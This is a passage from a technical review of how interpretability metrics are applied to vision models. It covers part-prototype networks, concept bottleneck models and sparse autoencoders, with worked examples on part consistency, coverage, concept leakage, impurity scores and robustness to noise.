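In PIP-Net, the noise barely changes what the classifier uses. The prototypes' peaks stay in the same cells and the scores stay the same, but the highlighted box changes by 43%. This is as large a change as sliding a square box sideways by about 27% of its width.

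ProtoPool shows the opposite mismatch. Its peaks move by an average of 1.73 cells (about 55 pixels) and its patterns change almost completely, but its boxes change only slightly more than PIP-Net's. Relevance propagation starts from the peak, so Schlinge and colleagues expected a larger change in the picture. They take the mismatch as a sign that the feature vectors are poorly separated.

Another possibility is that the saliency maps depend more on the photograph than on the prototype. Schlinge and colleagues observed that the most important regions usually follow the outline of the bird. An outline would look much the same whichever cell the propagation started from.

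### Are saliency maps better for disentangled networks?

In their first preprint, Schlinge and colleagues concluded that noise in irrelevant pixels generally influences relevance propagation. In the later version, they added that how well relevance propagation works depends strongly on how disentangled the embedding space is. They considered the saliency maps most accurate for PIP-Net, followed by ProtoPNet and then ProtoPool. The three networks rank in the same order on location contrast.

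When Schlinge and colleagues altered the whole picture in seven ways, ProtoPool's scores changed by 49.3%. Noise added only outside its boxes changed them by 44.0%, so the boxes seem to leave out much of what matters. For ProtoPNet, the corresponding figures are 16.9% and 3.7%, so its boxes probably contain many of the relevant pixels. The comparison is rough because the seven alterations are stronger than noise alone.

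But a score can also stay the same because the prototype hardly reacts to noise anywhere. PIP-Net's scores changed by only 0.5% even when the alterations covered the whole picture. A simple control would add the same noise inside the box and leave the rest untouched. If PIP-Net's scores still changed by only 0.03%, the test could not show whether its boxes are in the right place.

Three networks are also too few to establish a correlation. They can be ordered in six ways, so two unrelated measures would produce the same order one time in six. The networks differ in their similarity formulas and training as well as in how disentangled they are.

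TesNet was the most robust network in the benchmark by Sacha and colleagues. It has two losses that keep its prototypes apart, one within classes and one between them. When Sacha and colleagues removed both losses, the score dropped by 1.6% instead of 3.4%, so the losses weren't the reason for the robustness. They suspect the reason is TesNet's similarity function, which projects cell vectors onto prototypes instead of measuring the distance between them.

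A more direct test would be to train one architecture several times, with a stronger diversity loss each time. If Schlinge and colleagues are right, the saliency maps should become more accurate as the prototypes move apart.

### Does a prototype stay on one part across pictures?

A faithful picture can still show something that means nothing to people. To test for meaning, Huang and colleagues use part consistency, the share of prototypes that fall on the same part in at least 80% of the test pictures of their class. They use the same boxes and annotated parts as in their stability score.

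If a prototype's box contains the beak in 27 of 30 pictures and the eye in 20, its largest share for any part is 0.9, so the prototype is consistent. ProtoPNet's part consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6% across five backbones, so with each backbone more than two thirds of its prototypes were inconsistent.

Huang and colleagues think this is partly because ProtoPNet must separate species that share parts. A chipping sparrow and a field sparrow have almost the same wing, but a wing prototype for the chipping sparrow has to match only the chipping sparrow's. In their own network, they therefore let each species' total depend only on its own prototypes. With a DenseNet-121 backbone, this raised part consistency from 52.9% to 65.3%.

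The change also made prototypes of different species more alike. On average, each prototype had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with 11.8 prototypes in other classes, up from 6.2. The prototypes became more meaningful while contrastivity between classes fell. To keep two nearly identical wings far apart in the embedding space, a network may have to use features that no person would notice.

### Why purity can be high and consistency low

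PIP-Net's purity is as high as 93%, but Schlinge and colleagues found that its consistency over the whole test set was low, only slightly better than that of the other two networks. They point out that purity covers only the ten training patches that best match a prototype.

Suppose a channel responds in 200 photographs. The ten strongest responses are all on beaks, so its purity, which counts only those ten, is 100%. Of the other 190 responses, 90 are on beaks and 100 on feet, so only half of all its responses are on beaks. If the program illustrates the prototype with its best matches, a user will learn that the prototype means "beak" and then misread half of the explanations in which it appears.

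PIP-Net's purity score also came from the original 28 by 28 grid, whereas Schlinge and colleagues used a 7 by 7 grid, whose larger cells more often contain several parts. They drew their boxes from saliency maps, and these boxes move considerably under noise even when the prototype stays in place, so some of the inconsistency may come from how the boxes are drawn.

Carmichael and colleagues show that part consistency can depend heavily on how prototypes are located in the image. For the same PixPNet with a shortened ResNet-18, part consistency was 59.2% when they used receptive fields and 25.2% when they used interpolation. With ResNet-50, it was lower with receptive fields (47.9%) than with interpolation (53.5%).

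The consistency formula that Schlinge and colleagues print has another problem. It takes the average share over parts, whereas Huang and colleagues take the largest. Schlinge and colleagues do not specify whether the average includes parts that the prototype never covers. If it does, a prototype that always covers the beak and nothing else scores 1/15, or about 7%, while a box around the whole bird scores 100%.

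A more useful report would show how often a prototype falls on its main part at each similarity score. If the responses are reliable above a certain score, the program could hide those below it.

### Prototypes that are diverse but miss the bird

*Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) introduced two scores that separate being different from being meaningful. Zhu and colleagues also use two scores, one for distinctiveness and one for comprehensiveness. One score is not enough because prototypes can differ from one another and still leave most of the object unexplained.

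Lin and Wright assign a prototype to a part if its active region covers more than 20% of that part. They then calculate:

- Coverage = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of prototypes assigned to at least one part and R is the share of parts with at least one prototype
- Diversity = 1 − (redundancy + imbalance)/2

Redundancy is the average intersection over union between prototypes assigned to the same part. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, of the number of prototypes per part. It is 0 if every part has the same number.

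Their own network, DAPL, has ten attention heads, which are separate units that each combine information from different places in the image. Each of a species' ten prototypes belongs to a different head. One version also uses outlines of the birds during training to penalise responses to the background. On the bird pictures, the results were:

| Network | Diversity | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
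| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 | 76.7% |
| DAPL with outlines | 0.427 | 0.596 | 81.7% |
| DAPL | 0.277 | 0.589 | 81.6% |
| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 | 74.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 | 76.1% |

PixPNet has the highest Diversity and the lowest Coverage. If every part has at least one prototype, so that R is 1, its Coverage of 0.250 means that only about 14% of its prototypes are assigned to any part. For DAPL with outlines, the share would be about 42%.

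A network can have high Diversity and low Coverage because Diversity ignores prototypes that are not assigned to a part. For example, a network might have 2,000 prototypes, with two responding to separate areas of each of the 15 parts and the other 1,970 responding to the sky. Its Diversity would be a perfect 1, but its Coverage would be only 0.03.

PixPNet's prototypes may still respond to the bird despite their low Coverage, because a prototype that responds to a small patch of a large wing may cover less than 20% of the wing and remain unassigned. Carmichael and colleagues reported part consistency of 48% to 70% for their main versions of PixPNet, though with different backbones and a fixed box.

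Both scores can also be misleading at the same time. If every prototype covers the whole bird, each is assigned to every part, so Coverage is 1. Redundancy is 1 and imbalance is 0, so Diversity is 0.5. This network would beat every network in the table on both scores, even though all ten prototypes would show the user the same whole bird. This happens because the assignment rule divides the overlap by the size of the part and ignores the size of the prototype's region. Requiring most of that region to lie on the part would prevent it.

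### When annotated parts are a poor standard

Tests of meaning depend on which parts people marked. CUB-200 marks 15 parts with one point each and counts left and right wings, eyes and legs separately. If the birds face left in half of the pictures and right in the rest, a prototype that always finds the visible wing may reach only 50% for either wing. It would fail the 80% threshold unless its box usually contained another part, such as the back.

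Hidden parts cause a similar problem. A perfect leg prototype can score at most 75% if the leg is hidden in a quarter of the pictures. Carmichael and colleagues therefore count only the pictures in which a part is visible.

Some meaningful prototypes don't correspond to any single part. A prototype for yellow feathers might match the breast in one picture and the head in another, but a user would easily understand it. A part label such as "wing" can also be too coarse. Lin and Wright note that one prototype may represent the tip of a wing and another the bar across it.

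Scores based on parts can also penalise a faithful explanation. If a network uses the water behind an albatross, a faithful explanation should show the water, although that lowers Coverage. Lin and Wright found that DAPL was most accurate, at 82.02%, when they allowed its prototypes a moderate amount of background. A low part score can therefore indicate a problem with the network's reasoning, with the explanation of that reasoning, or with the list of parts.

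### What people make of the explanations

Studies with people don't need a fixed list of parts. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested four explanation methods, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, participants saw the explanation for a prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they compared explanations for several possible answers and had to choose the right answer.

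Participants tended to trust the explanations even when the predictions were wrong, and the explanations were not distinct enough to help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The explanations therefore failed at contrastivity in its original sense. ProtoPNet's explanations for two species always differ, but this difference is of little use if both explanations look convincing.

It is less clear whether networks with better scores are easier to understand. ProtoPNet did better than ProtoTree in the user study from *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes*, and it has higher part consistency on all five backbones that Huang and colleagues tried. But the task in the user study favoured ProtoPNet, and two networks are too few to show a trend.

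In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers separately about the prototypes, the similarity between a prototype and its match, and the decision as a whole. Separate questions are useful because a prototype can be clear when its match in a new photograph is not. But the networks in such comparisons differ in many ways at once, so the results can't show whether contrastivity or continuity made the difference.

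Huang and colleagues object that studies like HIVE take a lot of human effort and give subjective results, so they built scores from annotations. Carmichael and colleagues use those scores but call them imperfect and consider human studies necessary to assess trust and usefulness. Neither approach can replace a test of faithfulness. A participant who sees a clear crop of a beak cannot tell that changes elsewhere in the photograph could remove a quarter of the prototype's score.

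## Can the two properties be measured for other concept-based explanations?

Part-prototype networks learn their parts without labels and find them at specific places in an image. Two other common kinds of concept-based explanation lack one or both of these features, so only some measures of contrastivity and continuity apply to them.

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from that list alone. For a bird picture, it might give a red crown a probability of 0.9 and a forked tail 0.1. The training pictures need concept labels, which CUB-200 has for 112 concepts. A user can correct a wrong value and check whether the predicted species changes.

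A sparse autoencoder explains an already trained network by turning one of the network's internal activation vectors into a much longer vector of features, few of which are active at once, and then rebuilding the original vector from them. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the 768 numbers x that describe an image patch become 8,192 features z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), and the reconstruction is W_dec z + b_dec. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the average size of the features. The features have no names, so researchers must infer what each one detects from the inputs that activate it.

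### Concepts that carry too much information

A bottleneck model can become more accurate by encoding extra information in its concept values, which is called concept leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two concepts and a class that is positive if at least one of them is present. If the concepts are independent and each is present in half of the inputs, knowing the first concept provides only about 38% of the information needed to determine the class. But when the concept labels had little weight in training, the model's values for the first concept followed the class more closely than they followed the concept.

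A leaking concept discriminates between classes very well, so it would score well on contrastivity in the original sense. High mutual information with the class is a good sign for an unlabelled prototype, but a named concept can have too much, because a value for "red crown" should not reveal more about the species than a red crown does.

Leakage can also make a user's corrections harmful. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both predicted nearly every concept and class correctly. They then replaced all the predicted concept values with the true ones. One model kept the highest possible accuracy, while the other fell 67 percentage points below it.

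### The impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, compare how well one concept predicts another in the model and in the true labels. They measure prediction by the AUC, the probability that a random picture with the concept gets a higher score than a random picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Their oracle impurity score takes three steps:

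1. For every pair of concepts i and j, train a small network to predict the true label of j from the model's value for i, and enter its AUC in a table.
2. Make a second table in the same way, using the true label of i instead of the model's value.
3. Subtract the second table from the first, take the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and multiply by 2/k, where k is the number of concepts.

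The result is 0 if the two tables are identical and cannot exceed 1. A second measure, the niche impurity score, detects information spread over several concepts. For each concept, it leaves out the model's values that correlate with the concept above some threshold and measures how well the remaining values predict the concept. The score is the AUC averaged over all concepts and thresholds, so 0.5 means that the remaining values predict no better than chance.

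Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested both scores on five made-up concepts that were moderately correlated. In the pure version, each value was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, the exact value within these ranges encoded the other four concepts. The oracle score was 4.7% for the pure version and 22.6% for the impure one, and the niche score was 66.3% and 72.4%. The mutual information gap, a standard measure of disentanglement, was 99.9% for both versions.

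### Two concepts that belong close together

Birds with a red crown often have a red nape too. Suppose that of 100 birds, 40 have both, 40 have neither, 10 have only the crown and 10 have only the nape. If a model predicts both concepts correctly for every bird, its values for each concept form a list of 100 zeros and ones, and the cosine distance between the two lists is 0.2. Any other distance would mean that some of the model's predictions were wrong.

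If training forces the crown value to carry no information about the nape, the model must report a red crown equally often for birds with and without a red nape. At best, it then judges the crown correctly for all 20 birds with only one red part, but for only 25 of the 40 with both and 25 of the 40 with neither. Its accuracy for the crown drops from 100% to 70%.

The oracle impurity score takes the correlation into account. Here it is for three models, including one that leaks by using four different values for the four combinations of crown and nape:

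| Model | AUC for its own concept | AUC for the other concept | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on every bird | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Leaking | 1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Concepts forced apart | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The true labels also have AUCs of 1 and 0.8, so the first model is ideal even though its concepts are close together. Many of the concept labels in CUB-200 are highly correlated, which is why Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reject measures that reward concepts for being independent. Without labels, researchers have no reference value for the distance between two prototypes and don't know how much they should overlap.

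### What the impurity scores miss

The model with its concepts forced apart has the worst score in the table, although it doesn't leak. The oracle score squares the differences, so missing information counts as much as surplus information. Researchers therefore can't tell from a high score whether a model has too little information or too much.

Parisini and colleagues found a related fault in "hard" bottleneck models, which learn the concepts separately from the class and pass on only zeros and ones. These models can't leak, yet their oracle scores were well above 0, and for some datasets they were comparable to those of models with substantial leakage. The score also varied a lot when the researchers repeated the calculation, because it requires training many small networks. The niche score was very high for hard models as well. (The survey *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations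 of Concept-based Models* by Sinha and Zhang (2025) reports that hard values leak more than soft ones, which can't be true of models trained this way.)

Parisini and colleagues propose two scores that count only surplus information:

- concepts-task leakage = how much more mutual information a concept has with the class in the model than in the true labels
- interconcept leakage = how much more mutual information two concepts have with each other in the model than in the true labels

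Both leakage scores are normalised by entropy, and negative differences count as 0. In the crown and nape example, interconcept leakage is 0.72 for the leaking model. It can be 0 for the model whose concepts are forced apart, so researchers still have to check whether the concepts are accurate. Across bottleneck models trained on the bird pictures, the correlation with the harm done by correcting concepts was 0.72 for concepts-task leakage, 0.67 for interconcept leakage and 0.44 for oracle impurity. Researchers still use the impurity scores, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

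None of these scores measures where in the picture the model finds a concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compared models that differed in how much their concept predictions depended on irrelevant regions. Both impurity scores indicated that the concepts were pure, whether this dependence was low or high. A "red crown" value that depends on the colour of the tail can look pure if crowns and tails are usually the same colour. Detecting this requires changing the tail's colour and seeing whether the crown value changes.

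### Do bottleneck models react more to changes?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared a bottleneck model with a standard classifier on the same ResNet-50 backbone. They used artificial bird pictures from an image generator with an internal layer of 15 concepts. They could change a picture by adding noise to the generator's input, which alters the whole picture smoothly, or by switching some of the concepts before generating the picture. They used only pictures that both models had classified the same way before any change, and averaged the results over five random subsets of 200.

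The table shows how often the predicted species changed. The last column is the average Euclidean distance that the bottleneck model's concept values moved.

| Change to the picture | Generator concepts switched | Standard classifier | Bottleneck model | Shift in concept values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, size 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 1.28 |
| Noise, size 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 3.26 |
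| Noise, size 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 4.84 |
| One concept | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 1.87 |
| Five concepts | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 3.61 |
| Ten concepts | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 4.46 |

The bottleneck model's predictions changed more often at every strength, but the differences were small. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference for five switched concepts was statistically significant. On RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes, the two models were about equally stable.

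Zhang and colleagues describe the bottleneck model's concept layer as comparatively stable because its values moved only a limited distance even when ten concepts changed. The evidence for this is weak. Switching ten concepts moved the values 2.4 times as far as switching one, but Euclidean distance would grow only 3.2-fold, the square root of ten, even if each switch changed a different value by the same amount. There is also no reference level for the shift, such as the typical distance between two unrelated birds.

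Most of these changes are also too large for a test of continuity. A bird with 10 of its 15 concepts switched is a different bird, so its explanation should change. Even the weakest noise changed more than a quarter of the predictions. Reporting the shift in concept values only for pictures whose predicted species stayed the same would be closer to the definition of continuity.

The results under deliberate attack were mixed. When the attacker altered the generator's input, the bottleneck model's prediction stayed the same for 23.5% of the pictures, compared with only 8% for the standard classifier. When the attacker altered the concepts, the figures were 41% and 44%. Zhang and colleagues also tested PixPNet, the part-prototype network with small receptive fields. Its predictions changed more often than the standard classifier's in all four settings they report. Under mild noise, for instance,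 they changed for 28.7% of the pictures, compared with 24.0% for the standard classifier.

An explanation can also change while the predicted class stays the same. Sinha and Zhang describe attacks on the input image that cause such a change by removing a concept, adding one or doing both, which is a direct failure of continuity.

### An audit of concepts in retinal photographs

In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) audited explanations one concept at a time. They took ten retinal photographs from each of four public datasets and examined three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The concept scores came from MedSAM, a medical image segmentation model that outlined the structures, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered a fixed prompt about them.

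The researchers divided each photograph into about seven regions and blacked out 50 different combinations of them, which made 2,000 altered pictures in all. For each concept, they fitted a simpler model that predicts how the concept's score changes depending on which regions are blacked out. This model shows which regions the score depends on.

To test stability, they added a date or a hospital logo to the photograph and measured the intersection over union of the explanations before and after. The ranges over the four datasets are:

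| Concept | Date, MedSAM | Date, Qwen | Logo, MedSAM | Logo, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.43–0.60 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.25–0.51 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Blood vessels | 0.66–0.72 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.25–0.43 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Optic disc | 0.96–0.98 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.45–0.99 | 0.43–0.67 |

An average over the three concepts would hide the main result, which is that each system is stable on concepts where the other is not. However, the low values may exaggerate the instability, because replacing one region in a three-region explanation already reduces the intersection over union to 2/4, or 0.5.

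Mollapour and colleagues also tested faithfulness, by correlating how much of a concept's evidence they blacked out with how much the concept's score changed. The correlations for Qwen's vessel scores were between 0.58 and 0.71 and statistically significant on all four datasets, while those for its lesion scores were between 0.18 and 0.45 and never significant. Yet Qwen's lesion explanations were almost perfectly stable when a date appeared in the picture, so here too stability did not guarantee faithfulness.

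The audit covers continuity but not contrastivity, because it never compares the concepts with each other, although the data would allow this. If the lesion and vessel scores depended on the same regions in most photographs, they might not be separate pieces of evidence. But some overlap is unavoidable with only seven regions, since blood vessels run through much of the retina.

### Do sparse autoencoder features stay active?

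Most research on the robustness of sparse autoencoder features concerns language models, where a small change to the input usually means a different wording. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) collects texts that activate a feature, has a language model write similar ones, and counts how many of these also activate it. Some features that look easy to interpret respond to only a modest share of the new texts. The texts that activate a feature most strongly can therefore make it look better than it is, as PIP-Net's ten best patches did for its prototypes.

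Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that paraphrasing a text mainly affects rare features. They studied autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. Common features almost always stayed active, but the probability that a rare one did fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as k rose from 32 to 128, even though the reconstruction improved. With a larger k, the features near the cut-off have almost equal scores, so a slight change in wording can reorder them. About 94% of the active features closest to the cut-off became inactive after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. A list of the five strongest prototypes has the same weakness.

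Some of these losses may be appropriate. A feature that detects the word "physician" should switch off when a paraphrase uses "doctor", but a feature for the medical profession should stay on. Deliberate attacks are a harder test, and *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that current autoencoders are not robust enough to monitor language models reliably.

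For images, *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) describes a test that adds noise and measures how well the autoencoder still reconstructs the picture. Good reconstruction does not establish continuity, because a different combination of features might rebuild the same patch almost as well.

### Which prototype measures carry over?

The measures for part-prototype networks fall into three groups according to what they need:

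| Measures | Requirement | Bottleneck models | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score change, rank change, activation entropy | One score per concept | Available | Available |
| Peak shift, pattern change, location contrast | A spatial map per concept | Usually needs a separate heat map | Available if computed for each patch |
| Part consistency, purity, impurity scores | Concept or part labels | Available for labelled concepts | Researchers must add labels |

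The first group transfers directly, but the formulas need care. Score change divides by the original score, so if a concept's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the change is 100%, although the concept is almost certainly absent both times. If a sparse feature rises from 0, the formula divides by zero. Following only the five strongest concepts avoids both problems but misses a concept that newly appears. Rank change is not very useful for the thousands of sparse features tied at zero, so the overlap between the sets of active features is a better measure.

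Activation entropy is easy to compute for sparse features but not very informative. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features of a language model that reappeared when the autoencoder was retrained were active at 0.44% of word positions on average, compared with 0.18% for those that did not reappear. A feature active at 0.44% of positions has a base-10 entropy below 0.02 across all word positions, whatever it detects. The same paper uses a different entropy, which measures the variety of words that activate a feature. A high value of this entropy can be a good sign, because a feature for a general concept should respond to many different words.

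The second group requires locations. Bottleneck models often condense the whole picture into one vector before they predict the concepts, so researchers would have to add heat maps and could mistake an unstable heat map for an unstable concept. Sparse autoencoders for images often avoid this problem. The one in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) learns from the activations of individual patches in a vision transformer, so each feature has a map of values across the patches. But a vision transformer exchanges information between all patches, so this map has the same limits as a prototype's similarity map.

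Distances between vectors can also be measured for sparse autoencoders, because each feature has its own column in the matrix W_dec, just as each ProtoPNet prototype has a vector. The aircraft autoencoder learns from activations with their average subtracted, which removes the common offset that can hide differences between ProtoPNet's prototypes. The average distance would still reveal little, because two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so even 8,192 random features would have an average cosine distance of about 1. The distance from each feature to its nearest neighbour would be more informative, since it would show near copies that the average hides.
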